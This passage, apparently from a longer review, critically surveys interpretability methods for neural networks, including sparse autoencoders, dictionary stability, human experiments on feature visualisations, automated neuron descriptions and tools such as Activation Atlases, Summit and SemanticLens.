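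In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) automated a test that needs no labels. They average each channel over the image, as Szeliga does, find the five photographs that activate it most, and use another network to measure how similar these photographs look. If a neuron has one meaning, its top photographs should look alike. To check the measure, they used it to predict people's judgements about which of two photographs would activate a neuron. The predictions matched those judgements reasonably well only in the early layers, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, so they confined their main analysis to an early layer.

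The test uses only the five strongest responses, so it can also miss a second meaning that appears at moderate activations. Sampling the whole range of activations, as in the floppy-ear table, would reveal that meaning.

Klindt and colleagues then scored directions that combine several neurons in a CIFAR-10 network. Some directions came from k-means, an algorithm that sorts activation patterns into clusters. The photographs that most strongly activated these directions were more alike than those that most strongly activated single neurons. The k-means directions also scored higher than directions from a small sparse autoencoder, although sparse autoencoders later became the dominant method.

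### Replacing neurons with a learned dictionary

When a neuron fails such a test, a researcher can keep it and list its meanings separately. *NeuronScope* does this for language models by splitting a neuron's activations into components and clustering them by meaning. Alternatively, the researcher can replace the neurons with a *learned dictionary*, a new set of directions in activation space. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues foresaw this option, since their display works with any set of directions.

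In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tried to train networks without polysemantic neurons by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a model that has a single on-off neuron and has to predict which of four equally likely words comes next. Four separate features, A to D, each determine one word.

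If the neuron is active only for A, the model predicts A correctly and otherwise has to guess among the other three words. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is active for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours a neuron that is active for both words.

Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model alone and analysed its activations with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a small network that describes each list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few *elements*. Each element has a direction $d_i$ and, for each input, an amount $f_i$ that cannot be negative:

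$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i, \qquad f = \max\big(0,\; W_e(x - b) + b_e\big)$$

Training adjusts the directions, the weights $W_e$ and the constants $b$ and $b_e$ to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations. The second keeps the amounts small, so the autoencoder tends to use few elements at a time.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains the directions "cat" (1, 0), "car" (0.6, 0.8) and "ball" (0, 1). Either five units of "car" or three units of "cat" plus four of "ball" reproduce the activations exactly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalties are 0.5 and 0.7 respectively, so the autoencoder should use "car". The first neuron responds to both cats and cars, and the second to both cars and balls, but each direction stands for only one thing. Three directions can share two neurons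 as long as the things they stand for rarely occur together.

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with one layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 elements and looked most closely at one with 4,096. They argue that its typical element is easier to interpret than a neuron. But they found no satisfactory measure, comparable to an ordinary network's test error, of whether an autoencoder was working.

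The 4,096 elements were learned from 8 billion samples of the model's activations, compared with the 500 photographs Szeliga used. A learned dictionary is therefore a population-level analysis, although researchers also use it to explain single cases by listing the elements that one input activates. Like a semantic dictionary, it can show each element with pictures or example texts, but the meaning of every element depends on the samples used to learn the dictionary. For example, an autoencoder trained on photographs without snow would probably not learn a snow element.

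Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, describe several of these algorithms with one formula. All of them approximate a matrix of activations by multiplying amounts by directions, and they differ in what they allow:

| Method | Main constraint |
|---|---|
| k-means | Each input uses exactly one element |
| Principal component analysis | The directions are at right angles |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | No amount or direction contains a negative number |
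| Sparse autoencoder | A small network calculates the amounts, and few are above zero |

The groups for a single Labrador photograph and the 4,096 elements for a language model come from the same family of methods. Autoencoders became popular largely because researchers can train them like other neural networks, in batches on very large datasets.

### Whether the elements are useful

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers have tried to judge learned dictionaries by how useful they are. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionary elements could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's language models. They compared these with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's activations whose weights are learned from labelled examples.

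The team made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also changed some harmful-looking requests to make them innocent, for example by asking only for a text's word count. The final test used datasets, jailbreaks and changes of this kind that had not appeared in training.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on this final test. A classifier that used a single element could not fit the training examples. A classifier that used about 20 elements fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

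The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations. These probes also did worse on the new kinds of prompt, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information. Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

The comparison is a fair test of detecting something already labelled. It is a weaker test of discovery, since a probe can only find what someone has thought to label. The elements did help with discovery here by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in trivial ways, such as ending in brackets. Correcting this before the comparison may even have helped the probe, which could otherwise have relied on the brackets.

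Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) weakened this defence in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, where they got similar results with simple methods that don't use SAEs, including for finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data. They recount in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team compared them with a strong alternative. The two negative results aren't fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

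*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites positive results too, in studies where SAEs helped remove a bias from a classifier, find undesirable features in a model that predicts people's preferences, and stop a model from writing a certain kind of code. But it objects that each study covers only one example and that their comparisons vary in rigour. Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to help explore mysterious failures, and they mention a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, that seems to reduce some known faults.

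Smith and colleagues also identify a problem with how dictionaries are scored. Researchers usually pick elements at random and average how interpretable they are, which ignores how often each one appears. Suppose a dictionary has 95 clear elements that are each active on 0.1% of inputs, and five unclear ones that are each active on half of inputs. About 95% of the elements picked at random would be clear, but only about 4% of the entries a reader meets would be.

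### Whether two runs find the same elements

If the elements reflect something in the network, training the autoencoder again from a different random start should find them again. Fel and colleagues tested this on DINOv2, a large image model, by training each method four times. They paired the elements of two dictionaries one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity between partners. An average of 1 means the two dictionaries have the same directions.

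| Method | Stability | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| SAE that keeps only the largest amounts (TopK) | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| SAE with a penalty on the amounts | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Archetypal SAE (relaxed version) | 0.927 | 89.3% |

Fel and colleagues take a score of around 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts reappear in a second run and the other half are new. The average alone can't show this, because it would be 0.54 whether half the elements matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.08, or every element had a similarity of 0.54. In either case, someone who explained a photograph with one run's elements might get a different explanation from the next run's.

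The archetypal SAE in the last row is the proposed remedy. It builds each dictionary element from a weighted average of typical real activations, chosen by k-means. The relaxed version allows a small departure from that average. By these figures, it is as stable as the older methods and reconstructs activations almost as well as the TopK autoencoder.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue that the stability came instead from how the dictionary was initialised. Every run of the archetypal SAE began with the same dictionary, because the k-means step always produced the same typical activations. When the researchers gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same initialisation, its runs ended up with more similar dictionaries than the archetypal SAE's did. The table gives the average cosine distance between matched elements, so lower values mean more stable dictionaries.

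| Method | DINOv2 | Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, different starts | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal SAE, same start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary SAE, same start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

They also trained both kinds of autoencoder from different starting points and tracked them over 50 million tokens of text. The distance between the ordinary runs, on a slightly looser measure, fell to about 0.17, while that between the archetypal runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. Training on the data therefore brings ordinary autoencoders closer to a shared solution, and the archetypal constraint slowed this.

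Brzozowski and Chung found a second problem, which affects any score based on cosine similarity. If the activations have a large average, they point in similar directions whatever they represent. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their average, (10, 0), is subtracted. Among the typical activations from DINOv2, the mean similarity was 0.298 before this correction and about zero afterwards. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised their data, which would have removed the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

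The rebuttal is convincing about the shared starting point, a design flaw in the original comparison that a larger experiment would not fix. The finding that archetypal runs converge more slowly is less certain because it comes from one layer of a small language model with one set of training options, and the DINOv2 experiment used only images of rabbits. Brzozowski and Chung have also proposed a rival method for stabilising SAEs.

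Fel and colleagues report another benefit of the archetypal constraint. They made collages of four objects, such as gems, and checked whether the dictionary had an element that was active exactly when a given object was present. On DINOv2, accuracy was 0.95 for the archetypal SAE and 0.81 for the TopK SAE. If each collage contains four different objects from a set of 20, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so 0.81 may be less impressive than it sounds.

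Stable elements could still be wrong, since an algorithm can make the same mistake in every run. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested correctness directly by creating artificial data from features they had chosen. In the paper's conference version, three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of these features, although they explained around 71% of the variation in the data.

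A few strong features can produce such a gap. If 10 of 100 independent features each account for 7% of the variation and the other 90 share the remaining 30%, an autoencoder that finds only the strong ones explains 70% of the variation. Artificial data may not resemble a real network's activations, so the recovery rate in a language model could be higher or lower. But good reconstruction is not enough to validate a dictionary, so each element needs the same check against a wide range of inputs as the floppy-ear neuron.

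Researchers still use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites papers from this year that use SAEs to find hidden triggers in language models and make models forget particular concepts. It also cites one that returns to ordinary neurons and argues that they are enough to describe a language model's circuits compactly.

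## Making the results readable to people

People have to read the results and draw the right conclusions from them, whether researchers study neurons or the elements of a learned dictionary. Szeliga concedes that the thesis's results have "low legibility" and that using them requires a good understanding of the process. Pictures and written descriptions should be easier to read, and several research groups have tested whether they are.

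### What a heat map demands of its reader

The thesis shows each statistic as a set of heat maps, one for each of eight points during training. The colours run from dark blue (low) to dark red (high), and a separate table gives the range.

Readers need to know which statistic a map shows to interpret its colours. Dark red marks the neurons whose activations are closest to a normal distribution in the maps of normality, but neurons that are very far from one in the maps of skewness. The captions don't always identify the statistic correctly, because the maps of the number of active classes are captioned "neuron sensitivity", which is the thesis's name for a different score.

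Readers also need to know what score to expect by chance. After 50 epochs, the darkest red in the class sensitivity map represents 0.53. By the earlier calculations, a neuron unrelated to class can score 0.48 and a perfect dog detector only 0.2, so the darkest cell may be barely above chance. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neighbouring red cells have no more in common than distant ones in the same layer.

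Szeliga asserts this drawback without having asked anyone to read the maps. A fairly simple test would have engineers and laypeople answer questions such as "Which layer has the most dead neurons?" or "Does this neuron distinguish dogs from cats?", using either the maps or a table of the same numbers.

Some of the difficulty comes from this display, not from population statistics in general. A fixed colour scale with a mark at the chance level would remove part of it. The result can also be given without a colour scale, in a sentence such as "95% of the time, a photograph of a dog activates this neuron more than another photograph does".

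### Choosing the photograph that excites a neuron

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tests pictures with a task that has right and wrong answers. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a channel of GoogLeNet and nine that activate it very little. The participant also sees two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and has to choose the one that activates it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

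In the first experiment, the ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time when the reference images were generated by the 2017 feature visualisation method, and 92% of the time when they were real photographs. On the trials they got right, participants were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance.

In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 91% for photographs and 72% for drawn pictures. Photographs also did better when participants saw only one strongly activating image, by 73% to 64%.

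The second experiment compared laypeople with people who knew about feature visualisation or at least about this type of network. Borowski and colleagues expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference, though with 23 participants they could have missed a modest one. The result still suggests that matching pictures takes much less expertise than reading a map of statistics. Participants also did about equally well on channels the researchers had picked for their clear pictures and on randomly chosen ones, which is evidence that published examples are not unusually easy.

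One might object that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the images to be judged are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. This is a good reply if the aim is to predict activations, but it doesn't show that people understood the neuron better. In the earlier network example, the tench, a fish, nearly always appears in someone's hands. A viewer who wrongly believed that a fish neuron detects hands would still choose the right photograph, because it would probably contain both fish and hands.

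The task was also deliberately easy. The researchers wanted to measure the most that such pictures could help, so they chose the two photographs from opposite extremes of activation. People would probably do worse at judging intermediate activations.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

A harder test is whether people can tell which part of a photograph activates a channel, such as the fish or the hands. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took photographs that strongly activate a channel and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a square in the average colour of the pixels it hid, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

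Pictures made by optimisation should have an advantage here, because optimisation adds hands only if they raise the activation. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Reference images | Lay participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn pictures | 67 | 69 |
| Photographs | 67 | 73 |
| Both | 67 | 68 |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66 | 70 |
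| None | 60 | 62 |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for drawn pictures, but its results section gives 67%. Each condition had 50 lay participants, recruited online. The experts were the two first authors, who had designed the task. Their results give a rough upper limit for the test, but they can't represent engineers in general.

Reference pictures of any kind improved lay people's accuracy by only six or seven percentage points, and drawn pictures helped no more than the others. People could do fairly well without reference pictures because the photographs themselves contain clues. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied patch.

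Accuracy also depended heavily on the channel. Participants found one that seemed to respond to a yellow-and-black pattern easy, but scored below chance on another. They tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation, so some of the questions may have been too hard, which would make it difficult for any method to stand out. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that drawn pictures help people see what causes an activation.

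Newer visualisation methods might do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the task with 174 people and includes MACO, the method that changes only the phases of an image's waves. Some participants saw no visualisation. Both the network and the visualisation condition significantly predicted whether participants chose correctly. However, the study used units from the output layer, where each unit stands for a class. A viewer who recognises a drawing of a dog can guess that covering the dog will matter, but this kind of guess is less help with a neuron deep inside the network.

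Görgün and colleagues tested their VITAL pictures on 58 people in three other ways. Participants rated how well a picture fitted a given word, rated how well a neuron's picture matched photographs that activate it, and described pictures in their own words. The second task favours VITAL, because the method builds its pictures from crops of strongly activating photographs. The third is more demanding, because participants get no hint of the answer. None of the tasks tested whether people could predict what the neuron would do.

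### Neurons against dictionary elements

Bricken and colleagues claimed that dictionary elements are easier to interpret than neurons, based partly on a comparison of 162 units, all rated by one of the authors. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues put the question to 481 people and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed their checks.

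The researchers chose 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to find ten elements in the layer's activations. They kept the element that was most often the strongest. Each participant did Borowski and colleagues' task, using photographs, for either neurons or elements.

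The first experiment showed that participants could choose the right photograph without understanding what a neuron detects. Suppose a neuron detects fish scales. The photographs that activate it most show fish, and those that activate it least might all show dogs. Given a new fish and a new dog, a participant can choose the fish without having noticed the scales. Someone who thought the neuron detected fins would do just as well, and so would someone who noticed only that it doesn't detect dogs.

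To prevent this, Colin and colleagues replaced the weakly activating reference photographs with others from the same category as the strongly activating ones. If there weren't enough, they used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to find broader categories. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Network | Shortcut controlled | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
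| ResNet50 | No | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1 | 81.5 |

The elements' lead in ResNet50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, so the shortcut probably doesn't explain it. However, Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and judged the control only partly successful.

Several of the same researchers later measured how much the shortcut can help. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which give almost no information about what the neuron detects. Participants' scores should have fallen to 50%, but they were 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

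These baselines can change how networks rank. An earlier study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel put ResNet-50 ahead of ViT-B/32, by 83% to 80%. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, so ViT-B/32 comes out ahead.

The shortcut may also have helped participants do better with photographs than with drawn pictures in the original test, because a category is easier to recognise in a photograph. It can't account for the whole difference, since participants still did better with photographs when they saw one strongly activating image and nothing to contrast it with.

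### What recognising a pattern leaves untested

A high score in these experiments means that people can see what a unit's strongest images have in common. It doesn't show that the unit responds to the same thing at moderate activations, or that the network uses it. Colin and colleagues checked the second point with gradient times activation, an attribution method. By that measure, the elements mattered about as much as the matching neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16. This is reassuring, but the result shares the weaknesses of attribution.

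An element can also be easier to recognise because it covers less. For the GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, the chosen element might cover only cats. Viewers would find its photographs more alike but learn nothing about the neuron's response to cars. A dictionary is meant to split up meanings, but a reader who wants to understand the neuron would also need the other elements, which the participants never saw. Colin and colleagues also leave dictionaries learned from a whole layer's activations, which are closer to normal practice, to future work.

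### From activations to words

Readers have to decide for themselves what a picture shows. Another approach is to convert a neuron's activations across many inputs into a label or a sentence.

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this with photographs in which people have marked objects, parts, textures and the like pixel by pixel. Let $A$ be the pixels at which a neuron is strongly active, across all the photographs, and $M$ the pixels marked with a concept. The score is their overlap:

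$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|A \cup M|}$$

Suppose a neuron is strongly active at 4,000 pixels, people have marked 5,000 pixels as "ear", and 3,000 pixels are in both sets. The overlap is 3,000/(4,000 + 5,000 − 3,000), or 0.5. A fur neuron that is active at 40,000 pixels, including all 5,000 ear pixels, has an overlap with "ear" of only 0.125. A neuron therefore scores lower if it responds outside the concept, as well as if it misses part of it.

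The method can compare networks by how many of their neurons match some concept well enough. But Colin and colleagues object that it can only find concepts on the list, and that matching a listed concept is not the same as being understandable. For example, a neuron that responds to light shimmering on water might be obvious to anyone who saw the photographs that activate it, yet match no concept on the list.

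Later methods let a model write the description in free-form text. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) traces this work on image networks from MILAN, which trained models to turn images into text, to MAIA, an AI agent that designs and runs its own experiments on a neuron.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues described the neurons of GPT-2 XL using a method that later work on language models followed. The method gives a language model texts that activate a neuron and asks it to describe the neuron. A model then uses the description, without seeing the activations, to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

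For example, suppose a neuron responds strongly to "cat" and weakly to "car", and the description is just "cats" (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Actual activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 8 | 10 |
| saw | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 |
| car | 2 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.97, although the description leaves out one of the neuron's two meanings. A low score can also be misleading. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* that it is unclear how well language models predict the activations of other models, so a low score may result from a poor predictor rather than a poor description.

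### Several descriptions for one neuron

PRISM, a method by Kopf and colleagues, can describe neurons with several meanings. It collects about 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them by meaning into five clusters and has a language model describe each cluster. If the five descriptions are very similar, the neuron probably has one meaning. One neuron in GPT-2 XL had previously been listed as "possibly monosemantic", but its PRISM descriptions included quantities and indefinite articles.

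To score a description, a language model writes ten texts that fit it. The score is the probability that one of these texts, picked at random, activates the neuron more than a random text does, so 0.5 is chance level. This is the AUROC used earlier for neuron labels. The table compares PRISM with the method of Bills and colleagues on GPT-2 XL, and with a newer method on the other models.

| Units | Older method | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
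|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE elements | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE elements | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the last column, but it unfairly compares the best of five descriptions with a single one. With ten fitting texts and 1,000 random ones, the scores of useless descriptions would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the best of five independent ones would average about 0.61. PRISM's best descriptions of neurons score well above that, so they do capture something, but its best descriptions of SAE elements do not. On average, PRISM's descriptions are about as good as the older ones or worse.

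Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons can be interpreted more reliably than SAE elements. The scoring formula may partly explain this result. As printed, it gives no credit when two texts produce the same activation, which happens often with SAE elements because they are at zero for most inputs. If an element were active for 60% of the texts that fit its description and none of the random ones, the printed formula would give 0.6, while the usual half credit for ties would give 0.8.

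Seven people also labelled the clusters for eight units and rated how closely related the labels were. For one neuron with mixed meanings, the human rating was 0.40 and the PRISM score was 0.38. This agreement is encouraging, but eight units is a very small sample.

### Newer methods and the problem of fluency

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) presents ROTATE, which describes a neuron using its weights instead of the texts that activate it. In a test on 150 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a judge saw a text that activated the neuron and chose the better of two descriptions, one from ROTATE and one from a method that used the most activating texts. ROTATE won mainly on texts with moderate activations and nearly tied on those with the strongest. This is a useful gain, but ROTATE requires access to the model's weights.

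*ADAG* (2026) has a language model describe separately what makes a neuron active and which continuations of the text the neuron promotes or suppresses. The two can differ. For example, a neuron might respond to the word "Eiffel" and promote "Tower", so a description of only what activates it would leave out its effect on the output.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* deals with neurons in image networks that may have no clear function. Every neuron has some images that activate it most, so a method that describes those images will produce a description even if the neuron has no clear function. The paper therefore also considers whether a neuron helps to distinguish between the network's possible decisions.

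These methods explain different kinds of unit and face different tests, so their results don't show which is best.

These methods all produce fluent sentences, so a poor description can look like a good one. Kopf and colleagues shuffled the texts between clusters so that the clusters had no real theme. The language model still wrote a description for each cluster, and only testing showed that the descriptions were poor, with scores close to chance.

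Precise wording doesn't guarantee that a neuron's description is accurate either. *NeuronScope* compares two descriptions of one Llama neuron. An older method links it to parts of specific US names, while the new method links it to towns and cities anywhere in the world, in any language or script. Both descriptions sound authoritative, but they predict different activations for the name of an Estonian village. Running a few such names through the model would be a better way to judge the descriptions than comparing their wording.

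### Confidence without understanding

Pictures can mislead people in a similar way. Colin and colleagues tested this in 2026 as part of a comparison of six vision transformers. They showed participants a drawn picture of each SAE element, nine photographs that activate it strongly and heat maps of where it responds. Some participants then clicked where they expected the element to respond in a new photograph. Others described the element in writing and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 377 people.

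The pointing score depends on how the response at the clicked spot ranks among all the pixels. If $p$ is the share of pixels with a response no higher than at the click, and $p_\mu$ the share no higher than the average response, a click above the average scores

$$s = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}$$

A click at the 95th percentile scores 0.95 if the average response is at the 50th percentile, but 0.88 if it is at the 80th, as might happen with an element that responds in one small area. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance for every element, but a random click would average $0.75 - 0.5p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the percentile of the average response written as a fraction. In the second case, that is 0.35. The scale therefore makes elements with small, well-defined areas look a little worse. These elements still did best, so this flaw is unlikely to have produced the finding.

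The table gives the pointing scores as percentages. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same element.

| Network | Pointing | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

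Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though they located its elements least accurately and agreed about them least. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is, and note that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretability.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Average confidence varied by only 0.3 points on a five-point scale across six networks. ViT-B ranked second for confidence and first for pointing and agreement. The earlier experiment by Borowski and colleagues is also evidence against it, because people were both more confident and more accurate with photographs. Confidence may therefore be a fair guide to which kind of picture helps, but a poor guide to whether a particular network's features make sense.

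Neither experiment measured over-trust directly, since nobody had to decide whether to rely on a network's answer. To measure it, researchers could show people a classifier's labels, some of them wrong, with and without an explanation, and count how many wrong labels they accept. An explanation that made people accept more wrong labels would be harmful, even if it was easy to read.

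## Choosing and combining the methods

Some of the methods take far more work than others, so it makes sense to run the quicker ones on every neuron and save the rest for the few neurons that look interesting.

### What each method costs

In Szeliga's network, one forward pass gives the activations of all 1,536 neurons, so 500 passes provide the data for every neuron statistic. Calculating the statistics then takes little compute, and Szeliga notes that the calculations can run in parallel because they don't depend on one another. Feature visualisation needs a separate optimisation for each neuron. With the 2,560 steps that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used, visualising every neuron takes 1,536 × 2,560 = 3,932,160 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass.

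The number of forward passes occlusion needs depends on the size and spacing of the patches. If each patch is 4 by 4 pixels and the patches don't overlap, a CIFAR-10 photograph has 64 patches and needs 65 passes, including one for the original. Moving the patch one pixel at a time would take 842 passes.

The reading times in the table are based on a guess of 30 seconds per neuron or photograph. For the statistics and ablation, they cover only the top 20 neurons, after a computer has sorted the results.

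| Task | Forward passes | Backward passes | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics for every neuron | 500 | 0 | 10 minutes |
| Gradient times activation for every photograph | 500 | 500 | 4.2 hours |
| Occlusion for every photograph | 32,500 | 0 | 4.2 hours |
| Ablation of every neuron | 768,000 | 0 | 10 minutes |
| A drawing of every neuron | 3,932,160 | 3,932,160 | 12.8 hours |

The drawings need about 24,000 times as much computation as the statistics, assuming the common rule of thumb that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one. The true ratio would be somewhat lower, because drawing a neuron in an early layer doesn't involve the later layers. Drawing only 20 neurons would take 51,200 steps and ten minutes of reading.

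The estimate of ten minutes for the statistics is for a reader who knows what the scores mean and what to expect by chance, whereas laypeople can match pictures to photographs without training. The drawings would also need new settings for such small images. For example, random shifts of up to 16 pixels would move a CIFAR-10 image by up to half its width.

### Activation atlases and Summit

Two systems from 2019 combined several of these methods. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and kept the activations at one random position in each. They used the UMAP algorithm to arrange these on a flat map, with similar activations close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and drew a picture of each average. They used gradient times activation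 to label each cell with the class it most supports.

A drawing of an average has to reproduce a combination of neurons instead of exciting just one. Let $v$ be the average activations in a cell and $h$ the activations that the drawing produces. The drawings maximise

$$(h \cdot v)\,\cos(h, v)^n$$

where the cosine measures how closely the two directions agree. Suppose $v$ is (1, 0), so only the first of two neurons should be active. Activations of (4, 4) give a higher product $h \cdot v$ than (3, 0) does, 4 against 3, although they also excite the second neuron. With $n = 2$, the objective is 2 for (4, 4) and 3 for (3, 0), so the algorithm prefers the purer image.

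The atlas led to a testable prediction. One detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's label changed to "great white shark". With a larger ball, it changed to "baseball".

They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about two out of five photographs, and in about half with the best patch size and corner. They also pasted in random noise as a control, to check whether the patches worked only by hiding the original object. They chose promising comparisons and tested only one network, so these rates don't measure how often an atlas is right. But the tests are better evidence than the pictures alone, because a mistaken reading of the atlas would probably have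 produced patches that didn't work.

In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) object that flattening the activations can distort which ones are neighbours. If UMAP placed fur and gravel in the same cell, their average might produce a picture of something no photograph contains. *TopoAct* groups activations before flattening them. Carter and colleagues also tried clustering, but judged the resulting pictures less interpretable. They acknowledge that an atlas depends on the sample and the map's settings, and that atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare.

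*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) summarises whole classes of photographs. For each photograph, the system takes every channel's maximum activation and records the strongest channels until their maxima reach 3% of the layer's sum. If the layer's maxima add up to 400, the limit is 12, so the system records only the top two channels if their maxima are 7 and 5. It then counts how often each channel is recorded for a class and identifies which channels in the previous layer contribute most to it. It uses PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages, to select the most important channels and connections. Each selected channel is displayed as a drawing, along with ten photograph patches that activate it strongly.

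For the tench, the early layers had detectors for fingers, hands and people but none for fish, and detectors for the fish's body and scales appeared only in a middle layer. Hohman and colleagues then looked at the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous, and found no detectors for people. This suggests that the network doesn't associate hands with fish in general. Bäuerle and colleagues later found the same association between tench and people in another network. Summit established that hand detectors are active for tench, but nobody removed the hands from the photographs to test whether the network needs them to recognise the fish.

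Counting strong activations also picks up channels that respond strongly to everything. Hohman and colleagues found five such channels, including one that responded to the frame of the image, and excluded them before repeating the analysis. A test that compares classes, such as Szeliga's, would be less likely to select these channels.

Summit took less than 24 hours to process all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a machine with eight graphics processors, and one class takes a few minutes on a single processor. The researchers evaluated Summit only through their own explorations and left long-term user studies for later.

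### SemanticLens

Both systems need a person to interpret the pictures. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) used the image-and-text model CLIP to do much of that interpretation. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in August 2025, according to their research institute, Fraunhofer HHI.

SemanticLens collects photographs that strongly activate a neuron, usually about 30, and crops each to the part that matters for that neuron. It uses real photographs because drawings often look unlike anything in the training data. CLIP turns the crops into lists of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the neuron. A user can then type "palm tree" and find the neurons whose averages are closest to CLIP's numbers for that phrase. To correct for background similarity, the system subtracts each neuron's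 similarity to an empty phrase. SemanticLens also uses a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to measure how much each neuron contributes to a prediction.

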